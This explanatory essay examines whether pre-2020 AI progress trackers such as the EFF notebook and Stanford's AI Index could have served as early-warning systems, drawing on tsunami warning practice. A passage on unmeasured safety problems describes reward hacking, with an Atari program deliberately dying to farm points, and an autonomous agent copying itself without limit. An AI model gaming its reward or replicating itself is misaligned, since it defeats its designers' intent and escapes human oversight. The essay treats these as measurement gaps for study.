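# Measuring AI progress before 2020, and whether the measurements could have served as an early warning

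## What an early-warning system needs, and what was being measured before 2020

Between 2013 and 2019 a few small groups of researchers began to record how fast artificial intelligence (AI) was improving. They collected the scores of AI programs on standard tests, the prices of computer hardware, figures for conference attendance and start-up investment, and experts' guesses about when machines would match people at various jobs. The direct ancestors of today's chatbots appeared between 2018 and 2020. These were large language models, which learn from great quantities of text to predict the next word. If a careful reader in 2017 or 2018 could have used the records to predict these models, measurement of this kind might also give warning of later and more dangerous developments. If not, it is important to know where the records fell short.

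That test needs a standard for what counts as a warning, because the word can mean anything from a worrying chart to a siren. The agencies that deal with floods, storms and tsunamis have had to define it more precisely.

### The four parts of a warning system

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) provides the usual definition of an early warning system, which is an integrated system that enables people, businesses and governments to act before a hazardous event and so reduce the harm. The definition has four parts. The first is knowledge of the risk, built from systematic data and assessments. The second is monitoring and analysing the hazard and forecasting what it may do. Third, an official source must communicate timely, accurate and usable warnings that include how likely the event is and how bad it could be. Fourth, those who receive the warning must be prepared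 to respond.

UNDRR says effective systems "may include" these four elements, which is weaker than requiring them. But it adds that a failure in one part, or poor coordination between them, could make the whole system fail. The UN's current programme, described in UNDRR's *Early Warnings for All*, still uses the same four parts as its pillars.

Tsunami warning shows how the parts of an early-warning system work together. Nobody can predict an earthquake, but seismic waves travel about 100 times faster than a tsunami, so the earthquake can be detected well before the tsunami arrives. According to *Tsunami Warning Centers*, a guide from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, staff at the American centres can typically send a first message to US and Canadian coasts within five minutes of an earthquake. They then check harbour gauges and deep-seabed pressure sensors to find out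 whether there is a tsunami, and they adjust or cancel the message.

On 26 December 2004 (still the 25th in Hawaii), a huge earthquake off Sumatra sent a tsunami across the Indian Ocean. According to NOAA's (2004) timeline, alarms went off at the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii at 3:07 p.m. local time. Seven minutes later, the centre told members of the Pacific warning system in a bulletin that their Pacific coasts faced no threat. Waves began to strike Sri Lanka, India and Thailand at about 4:45 p.m., though NOAA was still checking this time when it released the timeline. At 7:32 p.m., relying on a Reuters news story, the centre told scientists that a destructive ocean-crossing tsunami had formed.

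India, Sri Lanka and the Maldives did not belong to the Pacific system. Douglas Johnson, the director of the US National Weather Service, admitted in the Los Angeles Times' *Across the Globe, a Warning Sounded* that his service had no contacts for them in its address book. UNISDR's *26 December disaster* (UNISDR is now UNDRR) found serious failures in all four parts. Few people in the region had taken the tsunami hazard seriously, the Indian Ocean had almost no tsunami monitoring, there were no effective channels for passing on a warning, and people on the coast did not know what to do and had no escape routes or shelters. A measurement did exist, since seismologists on the other side of the world had located the earthquake within minutes.

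### Signals, thresholds and mistakes

An indicator is a quantity that people monitor because changes in it help them predict an event. For tsunamis, the first indicator is an earthquake's magnitude, considered together with its depth and location. The indicator is distinct from the event, and many large earthquakes cause no tsunami.

A threshold is a value of the indicator, fixed in advance, at which a stated action is due. Chatham House, the London policy institute, gives the example of opening cooling centres when the forecast exceeds 40°C. Tsunami centres use several thresholds. UCAR's *Tsunami Warning Center Reference Guide* reproduces those an intergovernmental group recommended in January 2006 for earthquakes less than 100 km deep and under or very near the sea. At magnitude 7.0 to 7.5, staff issue a watch or warning for a local tsunami, whose dangerous effects usually stay within 100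 km of the epicentre. At 7.6 to 7.8, the danger is regional, extending up to 1,000 km. At 7.9 or above, it can span an ocean, and staff issue a warning for every coast the wave could reach within three hours and a watch for those it could reach in three to six hours. They may withhold a warning where past tsunamis and modelling indicate no danger.

In 2004, the centre in Hawaii at first put the earthquake's magnitude at about 8.0, a serious underestimate, since seismologists later rated it at 9.0. But even 8.0 was above the 7.9 threshold. A better seismometer would have changed little, because nobody had set such a threshold for the Indian Ocean or decided what action it should trigger.

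In what follows, lead time is counted from a usable signal to the event, because a signal can exist for years without anyone turning it into a warning. The *Warning Value Chain Glossary*, a list of terms for people who study weather and flood warnings, counts instead from when somebody issues the warning, which gives very different answers. In the 2004 tsunami, Sri Lanka had a lead time of about 98 minutes counted from the first alarm in Hawaii, but none counted from a warning, because no warning arrived. Northern Sumatra had about eight minutes from the alarm, so the only hope was that people who felt the ground shake would know to run. East Africa had about seven hours. By the time the US State Department got its embassies in Madagascar and Mauritius on a conference call, at 10:15 p.m. Hawaii time, the waves had already crossed Mauritius.

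A warning system can go wrong in two ways. A miss is an event without a prior signal; a false alarm is a signal without a following event. Forecasters keep count of both. The World Meteorological Organization's manual on checking severe-weather forecasts, WMO's *Forecast Verification for the African Severe Weather Forecasting Demonstration Projects* (2014), sorts every case into one of four boxes:

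| | The event happens | The event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Warning issued | Hit (a) | False alarm (b) |
| No warning | Miss (c) | Correct non-event (d) |

The boxes give two scores. The hit rate, a / (a + c), is the share of events that had a warning. The false alarm ratio, b / (a + b), is the share of warnings that no event followed. Either score is easy to improve alone. A tsunami centre that issued a warning after every tremor would almost never miss a tsunami, but people would soon stop listening to it. It could avoid false alarms by warning only when the wave was in sight. WMO therefore advises forecasters to use the two scores together. It also recommends a sample of about a hundred cases, which is hard to collect for rare events, where warnings matter most.

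In March 2005, three months after the disaster, a magnitude 8.7 earthquake struck the same region and led to the other kind of error, a false alarm for anyone who treated magnitude as a signal. The Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Many flee a tsunami that never comes* (2005) reported that panic spread around the Indian Ocean and many people fled, but the only recorded wave was a small one at a tide gauge on Cocos Island, near Australia. Scientists at the Hawaii centre were baffled. Despite the false alarm, people were plainly right to flee.

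Another WMO rule also applies directly to AI. A forecast must name the event, the place and the period clearly enough that somebody can check it afterwards. "A program will beat the world's best Go player before 2020" meets this rule, unlike "AI is advancing quickly." To make checkable forecasts about AI in general, researchers needed measurements that stayed the same from year to year. For most of the 2010s, the best known of these was a contest in which programs named the contents of photographs.

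### ImageNet as an example of a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. ImageNet began as a collection of over 14 million pictures, which paid online workers had sorted by hand into more than 20,000 categories. From 2010, its makers held a yearly contest using part of the collection, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Every team trained its program on the same images and then tested it on a second shared set that was not used in training. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label was not among the program's five guesses.

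The best published score at a given date is the state of the art. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists these winning results:

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A system from before deep learning | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

AlexNet was a deep neural network, a program with many layers of numbers that are adjusted by training on examples. Its victory led much of the field to turn to this method, called deep learning.

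An outsider can't tell from error rates alone whether 6.7% is good, so researchers add a human baseline, the score of people on the same test. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the paper that documents the contest, puts human error at 5.1%, and most charts of the period use that figure for their "human level" line. It comes from one person, an expert annotator who had practised on the categories and labelled 1,500 test images. A second annotator got 12.0% wrong. The paper also estimates an "optimistic" human error of 2.4% on a sample of 204 images, counting an image as correct if either annotator got it right.

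The year in which machines overtook people depends on whose error rate is used. GoogLeNet was already ahead of the second annotator in 2014, but the first annotator was not beaten until 2015. The 2017 winner was the first to beat the optimistic pair, and only narrowly, ignoring the difference in test images. Accounts also disagree on which system first beat the 5.1% human error rate. *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet, but *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* had already claimed in February 2015 to be the first published result to do so. Both can be right if ResNet was only the first contest winner to beat it.

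The paper from February 2015 cautioned that beating a person on this test does not mean machine vision is better than human vision at recognising objects in general. Many of the human errors came from not knowing that a category existed, or from confusing similar breeds among the 120 breeds of dog, where a program with enough examples has an advantage. The human baseline was a reference line on a chart. Unlike with a tsunami warning threshold, nobody was required to act when a program passed it.

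The classification contest ended in 2017, with the winning error below 2.5%. The benchmark was saturated, meaning that scores were so close to the maximum that it no longer separated better systems from worse ones. Saturation can also make progress seem to slow more than it does. The winning error fell by 11.8 percentage points between 2010 and 2012, but by only 1.3 between 2015 and 2017. Relative to the error rate at the start of each period, the drop was 42% in the first and 37% in the second.

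### Why the counting began, and who did it

The methods behind ImageNet spread beyond that contest. In 2015 a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, learned to play old Atari video games and outscored professional game testers on 47% of them. Two years later, *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) reported that such programs played most Atari games better than humans, though not all. Top human players kept beating computers at the board game Go long after they had started losing at chess. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one, and to many observers it looked like a sudden jump.

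Until then, enthusiasts had kept most of the records, each within a single field. A Swedish chess association tracked the strength of chess programs, one researcher kept a web page of results in machine vision, and another did the same for speech recognition. An exception was Katja Grace's 2013 study *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, which compared the pace of improvement across six areas of computing. Grace went on to lead AI Impacts, a small research group in California that studies the future of AI.

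Broader efforts to measure progress soon followed AlphaGo. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine-learning researchers to predict, among other things, when a program would beat the best Go players after no more practice than a person gets. According to the survey, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. In 2017, Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation in San Francisco, merged many of the scattered collections, including Grace's, into one public notebook. Stanford University's yearly report, the AI Index, started the same year. Even experts had trouble keeping track of the field, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017). In 2018 OpenAI, the laboratory that would later release ChatGPT, published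 a count of the computation used to train the largest AI systems.

| Project | Who ran it | Active | What it recorded | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* | Katja Grace | 2013 | Speed of improvement in six areas of computing | None; a single study |
| AI Impacts' trend studies | Katja Grace and colleagues | Mid-2010s to 2020 | Long-run trends in many technologies, sudden jumps in them, hardware prices | Irregular, page by page |
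| Expert survey | Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans | 2016 | Researchers' forecasts for single tasks, for occupations and for machines that outdo people at every task | One round; results page revised until 2017 |
| EFF notebook | Eckersley and Nasser | 2017 | Published scores on benchmarks in vision, games, language, speech and other areas | During 2017 only |
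| AI Index | A group at Stanford University; Stanford HAI now publishes it | From 2017 | Activity in the field (conference attendance, investment), technical performance, comparisons with people | Yearly, with no 2020 edition |
| Compute study | OpenAI | 2018–2019 | Arithmetic operations used to train the largest AI systems | One addition, in 2019 |

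## The Electronic Frontier Foundation's notebook of benchmark results

EFF opened its notebook to the public on 20 June 2017. Eckersley's *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project* called it a pilot project and asked machine-learning researchers for feedback and contributions. EFF wanted the data mainly to decide which kinds of AI to start addressing in its legal and policy work.

The project was a Jupyter notebook, a web document that mixes text with program code and the code's output. Eckersley and Nasser kept the scores as lines of code, and the code drew the tables and charts from them. Anyone could download the data, or add a score and redraw the chart.

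### Problems, metrics and measurements

Eckersley and Nasser arranged the notebook as a tree. At the top are problems, which are abilities that a machine might learn, and a problem can have narrower subproblems. Below them are metrics. A metric is usually a benchmark together with one way of scoring it, so a benchmark with two kinds of score counts as two metrics. At the bottom are measurements, each of which is the score of one program on one metric at one date. One branch of the tree looks like this:

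| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Problem | Hold a sustained, probing conversation |
| Subproblem | Understand language and answer questions |
| Metric | CNN comprehension test, percentage correct |
| Measurement | Gated-Attention Reader, 5 June 2016: 77.4% |

Problems also have tags. Most name a field, such as "vision" or "language", but three compare the problem with human ability, which Eckersley and Nasser admitted was "a very arbitrary standard". The tag "agi", for artificial general intelligence, means that most capable humans can do the task, so a machine with general intelligence could too. "Super" means that only the very best humans, or human organisations, can do it. "Verysuper" means that neither people nor organisations can do it yet. An edition from autumn 2017 has 27 problems tagged "agi", two tagged "super" and none tagged "verysuper".

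### From a paper to a chart

The Gated-Attention Reader was a neural network for reading comprehension. A paper posted online in June 2016 reported that it scored 77.4% on the CNN test, in which a program reads a news story and fills in a name missing from a short summary. The previous best score was 75.4%, from March. The notebook records the new result in one "measure" command, with the date, the program's name, the score and a link to the paper.

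A later revision of the paper improved the result to 77.9%, which appears as a second point dated 1 December 2016. Eckersley and Nasser asked contributors to date each score by the version of the paper in which it first appeared. Without that rule, a contributor could easily have dated the 77.9% score to June, six months early. In their instructions, they admitted that they had not checked this carefully for roughly their first 100 measurements.

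That one paper produced eight points, two on each of four reading tests. It also reported a competing program's scores for comparison, which added two more points.

Most of the data came in larger batches. Eckersley and Nasser entered many vision and language results by hand. They also wrote scrapers, small programs that copy data out of web pages or pasted tables. One scraper read Rodrigo Benenson's website of machine-vision results, and another turned tables from papers on Atari games into measurements. In *Measuring the Progress of AI Research (Archived)*, Eckersley and Nasser (2017) credit eight earlier collections and surveys.

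Outsiders could also contribute by editing a table online and submitting the change for approval. Staff at the Allen Institute for AI used this process to report their own program's scores on school science exams. What outsiders added depended on what they worked on. The notebook's only music test, separating instrumentals from songs, comes from a 2017 paper whose lead author, Yann Bayle, contributed to the notebook and has the best score on the test.

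The notebook's data contained mistakes. In the ImageNet table, the entry for 2014 is a program called VGG, with an error of 7.4%, although GoogLeNet won that year with 6.7%. The first entry below the human error rate of 5.1% dates from April 2015 and is labelled "withdrawn". The next is the contest winner of December 2015. The February 2015 paper that claimed to be the first to beat the human rate is missing. Someone who relied on the notebook to date when machines passed the human rate, the best-known event of its kind in machine vision, would have been two months late, or ten if they sensibly ignored the withdrawn result.

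Smaller slips are easy to find. The chess rating of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, comes from Quora, a question-and-answer website. In an earlier edition of the notebook, Eckersley and Nasser gave two different reading programs the same pair of scores. Somebody corrected one of the pairs for the later edition.

A more serious gap was in object detection, where a program has to find things in a picture as well as name them. The vision scraper skipped the results of PASCAL VOC, a well-known object detection contest, and printed them in a list headed "not yet imported". All the skipped results use a score called mean average precision, so the code probably had no scale for it. On one of these tests, the listed scores doubled from 29.0 in 2012 to 59.2 in 2014, but Eckersley and Nasser never charted them, even though they already had the data.

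### What "solved" meant

Every metric has a "solved" flag and can also have a target score, which the charts can show beside the results. The printed list marks each metric as SOLVED, as not solved, or with a question mark, which apparently means that the metric is unsolved and has no target. The CNN test was one of these, so its chart showed scores rising but no target line to show how far they still had to go.

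The usual target was human performance. Only one metric changed from unsolved to solved between the two 2017 editions, and that change depended heavily on where the target was set. It was the Hutter Prize, a contest in compressing English text, which the notebook scores in bits per character. A program that is good at guessing the next letter needs fewer bits, so a lower score is better. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that people need between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The best program in the notebook reached 1.313 in October 2016 and 1.27 in March 2017, and the second score is just below the top of Shannon's range.

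A target of 1.3 would explain the change, but 1.3 is the easier end of Shannon's range, and the program had only just passed it. With a target of 0.6, the program would have needed to halve its score, and the metric would have stayed unsolved. Whether the metric counted as solved depended on the choice of human estimate, much as the result on ImageNet depended on the choice of annotator.

The flag was also slow to change. The score of 1.27 dates from 3 March 2017, but an edition that includes results up to 21 August still lists the metric as unsolved. Perhaps nobody had entered the score, or nobody had set the target at 1.3. The notebook was therefore more than five months late in marking the metric as solved. That delay hardly matters in a historical record, but in a warning system it would reduce the lead time by as much.

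Three other metrics concern fairness and privacy, such as adjusting a program so that its rate of false positives is the same for every group of people. Eckersley and Nasser marked these "solved" by hand because somebody had published a method, not because of any score.

### What the notebook held

The autumn edition contains 58 problems, 134 metrics and 1,702 measurements, up from 57, 129 and 1,636 in the earlier one. All five new metrics are science exams. Sorting the printed list by field gives these totals:

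| Field | Metrics | Solved | An example from the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 58 | 46 | *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Ms. Pacman* still unsolved |
| Board games | 5 | 2 | Best chess rating: 1631 in 1984, 3393 in early 2017 |
| Vision | 27 | 4 | Questions about photographs: 62.3% right in December 2016, 70.3% in July 2017 |
| Speech recognition | 10 | 5 | Telephone conversations: 18.4% of words wrong in 2013, 10.3% in 2017 |
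| Text | 17 | 2 | Questions about Wikipedia passages: best score 80.4 in November 2016, 85.9 in September 2017 |
| Science, mathematics and programming | 10 | 0 | Elementary science exams without diagrams: 61.3% right |
| Fairness and privacy | 3 | 3 | No scores |
| Other | 4 | 0 | Picking out instrumentals: 82.5% right, against 99% for people |

Overall, 62 of the 134 metrics were solved, which is nearly half. But 46 of those 62 were Atari games. Excluding all the Atari games, 16 of 76 metrics were solved, or about a fifth.

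Atari games dominate the notebook because their data was easy to collect. A typical Atari paper reports scores on dozens of games, so one pasted table yields dozens of measurements. *Alien* and *Amidar* have 20 measurements each, and at that rate the 58 games would account for about two-thirds of the notebook's measurements. One game seems to be listed twice, as "Pit Fall" and "Pitfall!". The total number of solved metrics therefore reflects how researchers publish Atari results more than it reflects the state of AI as a whole.

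Many of the scores also depended on testing conditions. In one paper, DeepMind's Atari program scored 1,620 points on *Alien* when play started after a random number of idle moves, but only 634 when it started from positions taken from expert players' games. The notebook labels the two conditions, but a reader who overlooked the labels could mistake the difference for progress or a sharp decline.

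Conversation was harder to measure. The only scores come from the Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest, where the best entrants got 89.2% in 2014, 83.3% in 2015 and 90% in 2016. Eckersley and Nasser warned that the metric was unstable because the questions changed every year. They suggested the organisers also give each year's questions to the best chatbots from earlier years, which would have shown whether the chatbots or the questions had changed.

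Technical work looked furthest from being solved. Eckersley and Nasser called writing programs from plain-language descriptions "a very unsolved problem". They knew of one good dataset for it, card2code, which DeepMind had released. A program receives a card from *Magic: The Gathering* or *Hearthstone*, two fantasy card games, and has to write the code that makes the card work in a computer version of the game. Their assessment was fair for 2017, but it gave no basis for predicting how long the problem would remain unsolved, because the benchmark was only about a year old and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

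### Worries without numbers

From the start, EFF wanted the notebook to include problems so hard that no one had yet built a good test for them. In the autumn edition, 34 of the 58 problems have no metric of their own. Ten of these are broad headings, such as "Vision", whose subproblems have metrics. The other 24 have no measurement at any level.

Safety problems had the poorest coverage. Ten of the eleven problems tagged "safety" have no metric. The exception is detecting pedestrians and cyclists, which matters for self-driving cars, but it has five datasets and no scores. Pedestrian detectors face the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as tsunami warnings, and Eckersley and Nasser noted in the code that they still had to decide how to put this trade-off on a single scale.

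Three of the ten unmeasured problems would matter a great deal in any warning system for AI.

Finding security bugs in code is the only problem tagged "unsafe", and it is also tagged "safety". Eckersley and Nasser explained that they weren't sure whether machines good at finding bugs would make the world safer or more dangerous, since defenders can repair a bug and attackers can exploit it. They mention a possible source of data, the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA (the US military's research agency) in which programs attacked and defended computer systems, but they imported no results from it.

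The second problem is how to stop an autonomous AI agent from copying itself without limit. Its entry in the code is one line long, with neither a link to a research paper nor an explanatory note. Most of the neighbouring safety problems have at least one of these.

The third is avoiding reward hacking, where a program gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The notebook gives an example from the Atari game *Road Runner*. A program may deliberately let its character die so that it can stay on the first level, where it earns more points than it would on the second. *Road Runner* is also among the solved Atari games, and the notebook doesn't record how a program earned its points. A program that had learned this trick would get credit for it on the chart, and the notebook has no measure of reward hacking that could show the problem getting worse.

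Eckersley and Nasser did not tag reward hacking "agi", because people are only partly resistant to it, and they gave addiction and self-deception as examples. They did tag safe exploration, which means learning that an action would be catastrophic without trying it, and wrote that most people acquire this ability between childhood and adolescence. They considered these problems with some care, even where they had no results to plot.

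Writing down a problem of this kind is useful because it adds to knowledge of the risk, one of the four parts of a warning system, and may prompt somebody to build a test. But an indicator has to be able to change as the danger does. If a laboratory had built an agent in 2018 that could copy itself from computer to computer, the entry on copying would have stayed the same, and a reader would have had to learn about the agent from somewhere else. Nobody could have set a threshold for the entry either.

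### One system for every problem

Programs in 2017 were narrow. The one that beat the best Go players, for example, could not read a news story. To track this limitation, Eckersley and Nasser added the problem of building systems that solve a wide range of tasks. Its one metric was to solve all the other solved problems in the document with a single system. They marked this metric as unsolved in the code, and it has a question mark in the printed list.

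This is a neat definition of generality but a poor indicator of progress. The answer can only be yes or no, so a system that solved half the problems on the list would not have changed it. The test also gets harder whenever somebody solves another problem, so the best general system could improve every year without coming any closer to passing. Read literally, the test also includes the fairness and privacy entries, which are methods for building systems, not tasks a system could perform.

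Eckersley and Nasser would have done better to count how many of the solved metrics the best single system could handle, and plot that number over time. They did draft some smaller tests of transfer learning, in which a program applies what it learned on one task to another, for example by playing the arcade game *Galaga* well after training on a similar game, *Xenon 2*. They left these tests disabled in the code, with a comment that they needed a clearer definition first.

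### How the project ended

The notebook was active for only about half a year after its launch. EFF has since added a notice at the top of the page stating that the project was active during 2017, has not been updated since, and is preserved for historical interest.

EFF gives no reason in the notice. Eckersley later left for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation founded by several large technology companies, but EFF does not connect his departure with the end of the project. The workload alone may explain why it ended. When people asked why a particular dataset was missing, Eckersley and Nasser replied that there were "a tiny number of us and this is a large task!" They hoped that a coalition of organisations would support the notebook until it became a self-sustaining community effort, and they acknowledged that it left out some measurements, including the speed and efficiency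 of training.

The code repository stayed online for longer. SourcePulse's *AI-metrics*, an automatically generated profile of the repository from May 2026, dates the last change to around 2021. That change was probably routine maintenance, since EFF's notice dates the last update to 2017. The scores therefore end the year before the first large language model appeared.

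## The AI Index and its yearly reports

The AI Index started in the same year as the EFF notebook, but its makers have kept it going. Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, conceived it because he thought people were "flying blind" when they discussed AI, according to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*. He formed a steering committee with members from MIT, OpenAI and SRI International, a research institute in California.

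Shoham's committee collected test scores, as Eckersley and Nasser had, and also measured activity in the field. Stanford HAI, the university institute that now publishes the Index, divides most of the 2017 report's data into "how much" and "how good". The "how much" measures, which the committee called volume of activity, include research papers, course enrolments, conference attendance, start-ups, investment and jobs. The "how good" measures cover technical performance, such as recognising images, understanding language and proving mathematical theorems. The committee also combined some of the activity measures into derived ones, listed tasks on which machines had come close to human performance, and invited outside experts to comment.

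### Counting papers, students and money

SupplyChainBrain, a trade publication, picked out two totals from the 2017 report: 18,664 papers in 2016, and 743 companies with venture capital in July 2017. Totals like these mean little without a comparison. In the second edition, Shoham, Perrault and colleagues (2018), in *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report*, set several of the AI series beside a wider one:

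| Measure | Period | Growth in AI | Growth in the wider series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 1996–2017 | 8 times | 6 times (all computer science) |
| Active US start-ups with venture capital | January 2015 – January 2018 | 2.1 times | 1.3 times (all such start-ups) |
| Yearly venture capital for US start-ups | 2013–2017 | 4.5 times | 2.08 times (all such start-ups) |
| Students in introductory machine-learning courses at leading US universities | 2012–2017 | 5 times | None given |
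| Job openings that require deep learning | 2015–2017 | 35 times | None given |

The growth in AI looks much less dramatic when compared with the wider series. Venture capital for AI grew 4.5 times, but venture capital as a whole doubled, so AI's share grew only about 2.2 times. The figure for deep-learning jobs, though the most striking in the table, is the least informative because almost nobody advertised such jobs in 2015.

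The number of papers depends heavily on what counts as AI. The eightfold growth comes from searching Scopus, a database of academic papers, for the term "artificial intelligence". For other charts in the same report, the committee used a set of keywords from the publisher Elsevier. By that count, China produced roughly 15,000 AI papers in 2017, a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 60,000 papers worldwide. That is more than three times the 2016 figure in the first report, a difference far too large to be one year's growth. Growth rates are more reliable than totals, provided the definition stays the same throughout the series.

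### The AI Vibrancy Index

The committee's most ambitious derived measure was the AI Vibrancy Index, a single number for the liveliness of the field. It combines papers, course enrolments and venture capital. These come in different units, so in the 2018 edition Shoham and colleagues divided each series by its own value in 2010 and gave the three results equal weight. In effect, the index for a given year is:

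(papers ÷ papers in 2010 + enrolments ÷ enrolments in 2010 + investment ÷ investment in 2010) ÷ 3

Although the three series have equal weights, the one that has grown most has the most influence on the index. Suppose that since 2010 papers have doubled, enrolments have quadrupled and investment has grown 12 times. The index has then risen from 1 to 6, and investment accounts for nearly three-quarters of the rise. If investment later falls by a quarter while papers and enrolments stay the same, the index drops to 5.

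Shoham and colleagues acknowledged that venture capital largely drove the index, and they encouraged readers to download the data and choose their own weights. A geometric mean (the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together) would have dealt with the problem more directly, because a 25% fall in any one series would have the same effect on the index, however fast that series had grown before. In the example, the index would fall by 9% instead of 17%.

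In the first report, VentureBeat (2017) noticed only two slight declines, one in venture capital and the other in the Vibrancy Index. The index very probably fell because it counted the drop in venture capital again. No measure of technical performance fell. A reader who used the index to gauge AI progress would have concluded that progress had declined, when investors had only spent a little less.

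None of the index's three ingredients measures what an AI system can do. The index could indicate whether the field was attracting researchers, students and investors, which is useful to a university planning its courses, but nobody could sensibly have set a threshold on it to warn that machines were about to acquire a particular ability.

### Attention before and after results

Counts of papers and investment measure attention to AI, which often rises only after a technical advance. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, but according to Shoham and colleagues, the number of papers on neural networks grew by only 3% a year from 2010 to 2014, then by 37% a year from 2014 to 2017. Some of the delay is the time it takes to write and publish a paper, and some early work on deep learning may be counted under other categories, such as computer vision.

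Businesses and politicians took notice later still. In 2015, information-technology companies began to mention AI more often on earnings calls, where managers discuss results with investors, and most other industries followed in 2016. Mentions in the US Congress and the British and Canadian parliaments also rose sharply from 2016. In the press, the share of articles about AI with a positive tone rose from 12% in January 2016 to 30% in July, a period that includes AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol. These counts gave no advance warning of deep learning. Attention seems to have spread from researchers to companies and then to legislators, reaching legislators about four years after AlexNet.

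They might still have helped predict later progress, since more researchers and more money tend to produce more results. But investors pay for what they expect, and they can be wrong. The 2018 report's chart of venture capital includes the boom of 1997 to 2000, which Shoham and colleagues attributed to the dot-com bubble. Companies can also adopt a technology before they know what to do with it. In a McKinsey survey for the same report, about half of companies had built AI into some business process, but most had not yet made the other changes they needed to profit from it at scale.

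A rise in attention may follow a breakthrough, precede one, or be unrelated to one, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which. A writer in SupplyChainBrain looked at the totals in the 2017 report and concluded that deep learning was "brute force" and did not deserve to be called intelligent, but an enthusiast could have cited the same totals to argue the opposite.

### Keeping a series of test scores going

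Test scores measure capability more directly, but they were harder to collect year after year. After the ImageNet contest ended, the committee could no longer get scores from the contest's own test set, so for the 2018 edition it used scores from published papers, which were measured on the contest's 2012 validation set. Researchers can check their programs against those images as often as they like and keep whichever version does best, so the new scores may overstate how well the programs perform. Shoham and colleagues plotted the two series separately and explained the change.

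Translation scores had a different problem, because the contest's organisers use new texts every year. The score for English-to-German news translation was 3.5 times higher in 2018 than in 2008, but it dropped in 2017, and Shoham and colleagues thought the new texts contributed to the drop. The EFF notebook had the same difficulty with the Loebner Prize.

The committee was less careful in the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), which highlights a claim that the time to train an image classifier on rented computers fell from about three hours in October 2017 to 88 seconds in July 2019, "in a year and a half". The interval is actually 21 months. According to a note under the chart, the 88 seconds also come from another project with a different accuracy target. Training certainly became much faster, but the two times are not comparable.

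The most important series in the 2018 and 2019 reports are about language:

| Benchmark | What a program has to do | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | Find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage | 67 in August 2016 | 95 in May 2019 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The same, but recognise when the passage has no answer | 62 in May 2018 | 90 in June 2019 |
| ARC Challenge Set | Answer the harder questions from school science exams | 27% in April 2018 | 67.7% in September 2019 |
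| GLUE | Handle nine language tasks with one system | About halfway from the first baseline to non-expert human level by October 2018 | Above that level in June 2019 |
| SuperGLUE | Handle a harder set of language tasks | Launched in May 2019 | 88.9 within five months, against 89.8 for people |

Programs gained 28 points on each of the two versions of SQuAD, which gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the right one. The gain took 33 months on the original but only 13 on its successor, even though the successor was harder. SQuAD's makers wrote the second version partly because programs had reached high scores on the original so quickly.

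Progress on GLUE was just as fast. Sam Bowman of New York University, whose group developed the benchmark, said in the 2018 report that no large community had yet formed around it, but he named BERT, a language model Google had released that October, as a likely baseline for future work. Programs passed the human level about six months after the report came out. In the 2019 report, Bowman said that researchers were solving hard tasks "just about as fast as we can dream them up" and that he didn't think the field had been in a position "even remotely like this before".

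He also insisted that nobody had solved language understanding. Programs could score well by exploiting statistical patterns in the test data, and could do very well on some tasks while reasoning badly on others. Researchers could see these weaknesses but had no clear, fair way to measure them. A reader of the 2019 report therefore had good evidence that language programs were improving unusually fast, but no reliable way to tell how much of that improvement would carry over beyond the tests.

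The committee tried one forecast that could be checked. It used Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, to ask the public whether a single language model would score at least 90% on SuperGLUE by May 2020. The median of 127 predictions was a 90% chance. No model reached that score in time, and none beat the human score until January 2021.

### Human-level milestones and missing measures

The 2017 report also had a timeline of tasks on which machines had matched or beaten people, and the committee added to it in later editions. The 2019 version runs from the board game Othello to the video game *StarCraft II*. The AI Index team warned against reading too much into the timeline, because each task was very specific and success at one was not evidence of success at others.

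The meaning of "human level" varies from entry to entry. In Go, it meant beating one of the best players in the world. In prostate cancer grading, it meant that Google's program was right 70% of the time, while the general pathologists in the study averaged 61%. In the video game *Dota 2*, it meant beating amateurs under restricted rules, but the same program lost to a professional team.

The timeline's dates are unreliable too. It lists ImageNet under 2016, but elsewhere in the same chapter the committee says a program first beat the human score in 2015. But the timeline does include a program reaching the maximum score in *Ms. Pac-Man* in 2017, while the EFF notebook still listed the game as unsolved that autumn. The strangest omission from the 2019 timeline is GLUE, a combined test of nine language tasks on which programs had passed the human level.

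The committee discussed the gaps in its data from the start, and outsiders also had complaints. VentureBeat objected that the 2017 report had nothing on markets outside the United States or on research spending by governments and institutions. It also pointed out that AI systems had less common sense than a five-year-old, which was not apparent from any of the report's rising curves. Shoham and colleagues conceded a year later that the first report had been "heavily skewed towards North American activities" because the project had few partners elsewhere. The 2017 report's enrolment series, which made up one-third of the Vibrancy Index, had come from Stanford alone.

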